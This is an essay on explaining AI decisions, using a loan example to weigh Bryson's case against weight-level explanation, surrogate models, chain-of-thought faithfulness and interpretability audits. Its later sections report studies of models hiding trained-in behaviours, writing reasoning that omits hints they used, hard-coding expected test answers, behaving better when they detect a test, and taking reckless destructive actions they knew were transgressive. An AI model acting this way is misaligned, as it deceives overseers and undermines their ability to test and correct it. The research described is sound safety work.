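In a 2026 laboratory study listed by MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, 36 people watched a robot sort objects by rules. They understood the robot best when they received an incomplete explanation and had to work out the rest, and less well when they received a full explanation or none. This fits Bryson's remark that too much information is useless, although an applicant contesting a refusal may still reasonably want the full explanation.

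Bryson doubts that transparency reduces performance, but her essay gives no measurements to support this. Whether it does probably depends on the task. If repayment depends mostly on income, job and debt in roughly the proportions of the formula, a neural network can't predict it much better. But a short set of rules is likely to do much worse than a network at recognising a pedestrian in an image, where thousands of small details matter in combination.

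A lender could compare an opaque system with a readable one by building both from the same past loans and testing their predictions on other past loans. But the lender knows who repaid only among the people it approved, so it has little evidence about applicants it refused because of their district. An opaque system that penalizes applicants for their district may look just as accurate as a readable one that doesn't, because the test leaves out refused applicants who would have repaid.

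### Fitting a simpler model to an opaque one

A vendor that keeps its opaque system can build a simpler model to imitate it. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network that has learned to penalise the same district. An analyst could then build the simpler model in five steps:

1. Collect a large set of applications, real or made up.
2. Run each one through the network and record its decision.
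3. Choose a readable form for the simpler model, such as a weighted sum of income, years in the job and debt.
4. Adjust its weights until its decisions match the network's as often as possible.
5. Count how often the two agree on applications that played no part in the fitting.

The analyst fits the simpler model to the network's decisions, not to whether people repaid their loans. A good simpler model should therefore copy the network's mistakes so that the analyst can see them.

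If the simpler model and the network agree on 950 of 1,000 new applications, the match is 95%, but all 50 disagreements could come from the penalised district. If 60 of the applicants live there, the simpler model would then match the network for only 10 of them, or 17%. An applicant from the district given the simpler model as an explanation would learn how the lender treats everyone else. The analyst can guard against this by reporting the match for each district and examining the cases where the models disagree, provided the addresses are still in the data.

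Even if a simpler model matched the network's decisions perfectly, it might reach them differently. If almost everyone in the district uses the same bank branch, the simpler model could predict refusals from the branch while the network relies on the address. That might not matter to someone who only wants to predict refusals, but a company that used the simpler model to explain a refusal could have a legal problem, because the CJEU requires an explanation of what the company actually applied.

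Analysts can also fit a simpler model to a single decision. A popular method called LIME makes many small changes to one application, records how the opaque system responds, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the applications most like the original. LIME shares the main weakness of input testing, which is that it can't reveal anything about an input the analyst never changes. The simple model may also hold only for very similar applicants. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) cites research showing that users can trust such aids too much.

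### When a language model explains itself

Language models seem to offer an easier solution, because a user can ask them for reasons. Many also write out their reasoning before they answer. A lender could have such a model assess applications and keep its text as an explanation of each refusal.

Sarkar argues that a model's account of its own answer is not really an explanation. When a user asks why the model gave an answer, the model generates more text in the same way as before. It has no access to the weights or internal calculations that produced the first answer, so it cannot report on them. Sarkar gives the example of two New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were.

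The argument is strongest for reasons that a model gives after answering. Reasoning that it writes beforehand can influence the answer, because the model uses that text to produce it. Researchers have tested whether such reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what caused the answer. They add a hint to a question, such as a remark that points to one of the options, and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out a cause.

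*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews these experiments, including one by Chen and colleagues from 2025, and reports that models frequently use a hint without mentioning it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some reasoning models even write that they see no hints in the question while demonstrably using them. An applicant's address could work like a hint, in that a model might refuse people because of their district but explain the refusal with a fluent paragraph about their debts.

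*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites more positive evidence from 2025, which found that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. This is likely the case for a long calculation, where the model has to use the intermediate results. A model may not need such steps to refuse a loan, so a lender has less reason to trust the reasoning it writes for a refusal.

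*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent with themselves, describes a way to check a model's written reasoning by testing inputs. The test changes the factors that the reasoning presents as decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Suppose a model used the invented lender's rules, including the penalty, and gave €5,000 of debt as its reason for refusing a loan. For an applicant in the penalised district with an income of €40,000 and two years in the job, removing the debt would raise the score only from 13 to 16. The model would still refuse the loan, so the tester would know that debt was not the whole reason. The paper suggests using the same kind of test in training to make models' reasoning more faithful.

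In an essay that appeared before most people had used a language model, Bryson writes that people often do not know why they do things. They learn to guess, partly from experience but largely from what others have taught them about themselves and about people in general. She therefore puts a bank employee's testimony in the same category as a simpler model, but only if the employee remembers well, understood the matter at the time and isn't lying.

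On this view, an unfaithful explanation from a language model is a familiar kind of failure. Sarkar similarly notes that people's explanations of their own behaviour rarely mention its psychological or neurological mechanisms, yet are usually good enough for everyday life. Unlike a model, a loan officer who gives a false reason can lose their job or be questioned under oath. But a model is easier to test, because a tester can give it the same application again with only the address changed, whereas a loan officer would remember the first one.

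## Is it useless to explain a network's inner workings?

Someone who has read a system's records and tested its inputs may still want to look inside it. Bryson's argument that an account of every weight would add nothing useful has four steps:

1. People ask for explanations of AI so that they can hold someone responsible for what it does.
2. Societies already hold banks responsible without knowing how their employees' brains work. An auditor asks for the bank's accounts, not for a map of the employees' synapses, the connections between their brain cells.
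3. A network's weights, like those synapses or the molecules of a table, are the wrong level of detail.
4. So nobody needs to know what each weight does in order to regulate AI, or even to program it.

Bryson used the bank comparison well before the Tallinn panel, but her early conclusions were milder. In the January 2019 guide, she says only that logs explain how a machine was built and operates, and that bank auditors consider this level of explanation sufficient. In the July handbook chapter, she adds that company auditors look for records, or perhaps witnesses, indicating that people followed proper procedures. She writes that regulators don't need to check exactly how a learning algorithm works, just as they don't need to understand the physics of torque to regulate cycling in traffic. Only the September essay calls the deeper explanation useless and extends the point to programming.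 According to InfoQ, she said in her 2025 keynote that nobody will audit what each neuron in a network does, because the audits in EU law are process audits.

The change from "sufficient without it" to "useless" matters because something unnecessary can still be useful. For example, a second witness to a robbery may be worth hearing even if a conviction doesn't require one.

### Responsibility, regulation and programming

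Bryson concludes that a full account of a network's weights is unnecessary for assigning responsibility and useless for both regulation and programming.

The bank comparison supports the claim about responsibility well. Courts convict embezzlers on evidence from ledgers and emails, and the NTSB traced the Tempe crash to decisions at Uber without explaining any network weights.

It gives less support to the claim about regulation. Bank regulators manage without neuroscience, but nobody has been able to offer them a readable map of a trader's synapses, so we can't conclude that they would find one useless. Regulators also want to prevent harm, not just assign blame for it. The bicycle comparison has a similar weakness. A traffic officer can ignore torque, but an engineer writing a safety standard for bicycle brakes can't, and approving an AI system for sale is more like the engineer's job.

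The bank comparison has no bearing on programming, because auditors do not build a bank's employees. The table comparison may even count against Bryson here, since a chemist developing a glue for tables has to think about molecules. Better evidence for her view is that programmers routinely build working networks without knowing what individual weights do. But that knowledge could still help them when something goes wrong. Bryson writes that developers who understand all the components of their system may be better able to maintain and debug it.

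### How a network differs from a bank employee

A bank's accounts are reliable partly because the people who keep them can go to prison. Bryson herself holds that a network doesn't fear punishment. She can answer that the company running it does, but the threat makes a company careful only about faults it could find.

Auditors also resemble the people they audit. Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a mathematician, make an argument much like Bryson's in an article for Warwick Business School. They write that people trust one another by asking for reasons, challenging the answers and checking for consistency, without inspecting anyone's 100 billion neurons, and that people could treat AI the same way. But they concede that humans can assume other humans have roughly similar goals and experiences, and that an AI system might pass all these checks while trying to deceive.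 They conclude that internal analysis still matters a great deal for safety and debugging.

Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that a developer can keep good records while the model has a fault nobody has noticed. Suppose a lender documents every dataset and test, but no test includes people who have recently changed their name, and the network has learned to refuse them loans. The records would show careful staff and good results. They would help a court decide afterwards whether the lender should have tested for this, but they would not have revealed the fault beforehand.

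Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks developers therefore have to look inside models. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he argues that outward behaviour is unreliable evidence about deceit, because a deceptive model would hide it. He compares testing for deceit by talking to a model with asking people whether they are terrorists. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues more generally that alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals people intend, "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because alignment concerns what a model optimises for.

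These arguments give reasons why people need such knowledge, but no evidence that anyone can get it. Amodei imagines that researchers have identified every concept inside a model and asks "So what?", the question Bryson used to dismiss deep explanation. He admits that a gap remains between theory and practical value.

### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can measure that value by planting a fault in a model and seeing which tools help an investigator find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench* with 56 versions of a Meta language model. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained it not to admit to it. The investigator was an AI agent that questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right, and it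 had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tools needed no access to the model's inner workings. They made the model continue raw text instead of answering as a chatbot (58.0% success), write the user's next message (53.2%), or begin its reply with chosen words (51.6%). The agent achieved these rates when a second language model supplied varied prompts for the tools. Without that help, the tools did no better than chat, partly because the agent often failed to use them well.

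The internal tools read or altered the model's activations, which are the numbers its units produce while processing a particular input. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks the activations into patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. How much these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average effect of internal tools on success, compared with chat |
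|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Weaker | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| From documents describing it | Stronger | Down 3.5 percentage points |
| From example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point either way |
| From example conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, which showed patterns related to AI governance and criticism of government that prompted the agent to ask about those topics. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the outside tools. None of the internal tools helped to find another behaviour, which was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the agent made a model with this behaviour write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked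 at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

The internal tools sometimes found a clue that the agent could not use. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder found patterns in this model related to the format of programming problems, but the agent still asked only general questions about puzzles and coding.

These results favour Bryson's priorities, because the most successful tools are a form of input testing, although they need more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window gives. The results may not apply to every kind of fault. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether tools that succeed with planted behaviours will succeed with naturally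 occurring ones. The results vary even among planted faults. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an auditing agent on models with planted biases in clinical settings. All three internal methods helped the agent find biases about race, but one made it worse at finding biases about age.

An auditor with good development records might not need any of these tools to find a planted fault, because the training data would contain the documents or conversations that produced it. But outside auditors may not get to see that data, and it may not reveal a fault that nobody planted. A newer internal method may help. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents using the method outperformed other approaches at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even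 without the model's training data.

In this method, one language model describes a set of activations in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the network's internal activity. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their main findings by other means.

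### Assessing models before release

Anthropic used this method when auditing its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the method helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviours and revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

In June 2026, Anthropic also included internal analysis in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and the analysis indicated that it was aware at the time that they were transgressive. A runtime log could have recorded the actions but might not have shown whether the model misunderstood what was allowed. A developer would want to know this because clearer instructions might correct a misunderstanding but would probably do little for a model that already knows it is breaking the rules.

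Input testing also provides weaker evidence when models can recognise tests, since a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in ordinary use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single task.

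That experiment used ordinary input testing and caught the model behaving differently when told about a test. It is harder to catch a model that works out for itself that it is being tested and doesn't mention it, because the tester may then have no example of how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

Anthropic has tried to measure evaluation awareness by examining its models' internal workings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company assessed Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the model's behaviour in audits, and an AI judge scored each one. The judge found that in 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives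 little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers therefore know to trust the behavioural tests less, but not how much less. Researchers might find out by suppressing the relevant activation pattern and rerunning the tests.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models and has a commercial interest in its methods. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work because, as *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* points out, the most powerful models are often proprietary. A regulator relying on analysis of a model's inner workings would need access to the model or a good reason to trust the company's account.

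### Is this the explanation Bryson called useless?

Bryson could reply that none of these methods explains what every weight does. Researchers use them to look for higher-level patterns, as she would presumably recommend. In the interview *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, says that combinations of neurons seem to matter more than single ones. A complete list of these combinations would be far too long to read. Amodei writes that Anthropic found more than 30 million in one medium-sized model, and that even a small one may contain a billion or more concepts.

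Some critics of interpretability research agree with Bryson about the right level of explanation. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule in the atmosphere. It argues that nobody can compress terabytes of weights into a paragraph without losing the rare cases where risks often arise, and it favours starting from patterns across many neurons. It also gives examples of disappointing methods. One kind of saliency map, which is supposed to highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's output, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

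The article calls the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent", which seems too harsh after the release assessments of 2026. Simple methods can also be useful. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", small classifiers that detect particular information in a network's activations. He called them boring but effective. He wants a portfolio of methods, each adding some confidence that a system is safe.

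Such methods might count as Bryson's kind 3.2, a simpler model of an opaque system, which she says is already available for neural networks. They don't fit exactly, because an ordinary simpler model copies a network's outputs, whereas these methods examine how the network reaches them. Batson describes how a language model adds numbers such as 36 and 59. One path through the network computes the last digit, 5, while others estimate the sum's rough size, and together they give 95. When the model is asked how it did this, its explanation is the method taught in school, carrying the one, which is not the method it used. A simpler model fitted only to the sums and answers would probably just be ordinary addition, and would miss the actual method too.

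If these methods do count as kind 3.2, Bryson's claim survives, but it applies to little more than an inventory of weights and leaves out most interpretability research. The disagreement over regulation also shrinks. Bryson would leave such explanations to vendors, and Amodei wrote in 2025 that it did not yet make sense to require companies to examine their models this way, because it was unclear what a law should require. He proposed only that they disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability.

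Bryson could also reply with a point from her keynote. According to InfoQ, she thinks a company that can't tell whether its system's outputs are okay had better not deliver the product. This rightly puts the burden on the company. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, the company has to find other evidence or hold the model back. But the rule also gives the company a reason to look inside the model, and if no other evidence is good enough, it can't release the model without internal analysis. Bryson can accept that for patterns of activations, but it weakens her broader comparison with synapses.

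### Robbins's case against requiring explanations

Scott Robbins, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, independently reached a related position. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019), which he submitted three months before Bryson's essay appeared, argues against a general principle that AI must be able to explain its decisions.

Robbins thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. Similarly, he thinks a refused loan needs an explanation but a move in a board game does not. One of his examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, which was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and on average 30 seconds faster. Robbins would judge the software on its accuracy, since the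 operator still makes the decisions.

He also distinguishes explaining how something happened from explaining why. If his daughter said she had raised her right arm and moved it forward at high speed, she would have explained how she hit her brother but not why. An account of a network's weights would also explain how but not why, which supports Bryson's point about the wrong level of detail.

Robbins sees a catch-22 for decisions that do need explaining. An explanation is useful only if a person can tell whether the system relied on acceptable considerations. But someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. He concludes that nobody should use machine learning for such decisions. Bryson is much less strict and would leave the choice to vendors.

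The catch-22 is less restrictive than Robbins suggests, because people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A lender may be sure that it should consider income and debt and ignore addresses, but still need data on past loans to decide how many points to take off for each €1,000 of debt. Machine learning can set those numbers in a formula that people can read.

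Robbins also recognises that some serious faults have nothing to do with the reasons for a decision. One system for spotting cancerous moles outperformed dermatologists but did badly on dark skin, even though it did not use skin colour as a reason for its answers. Developers can find such a fault by comparing the system's accuracy across skin tones, without explaining its inner workings.
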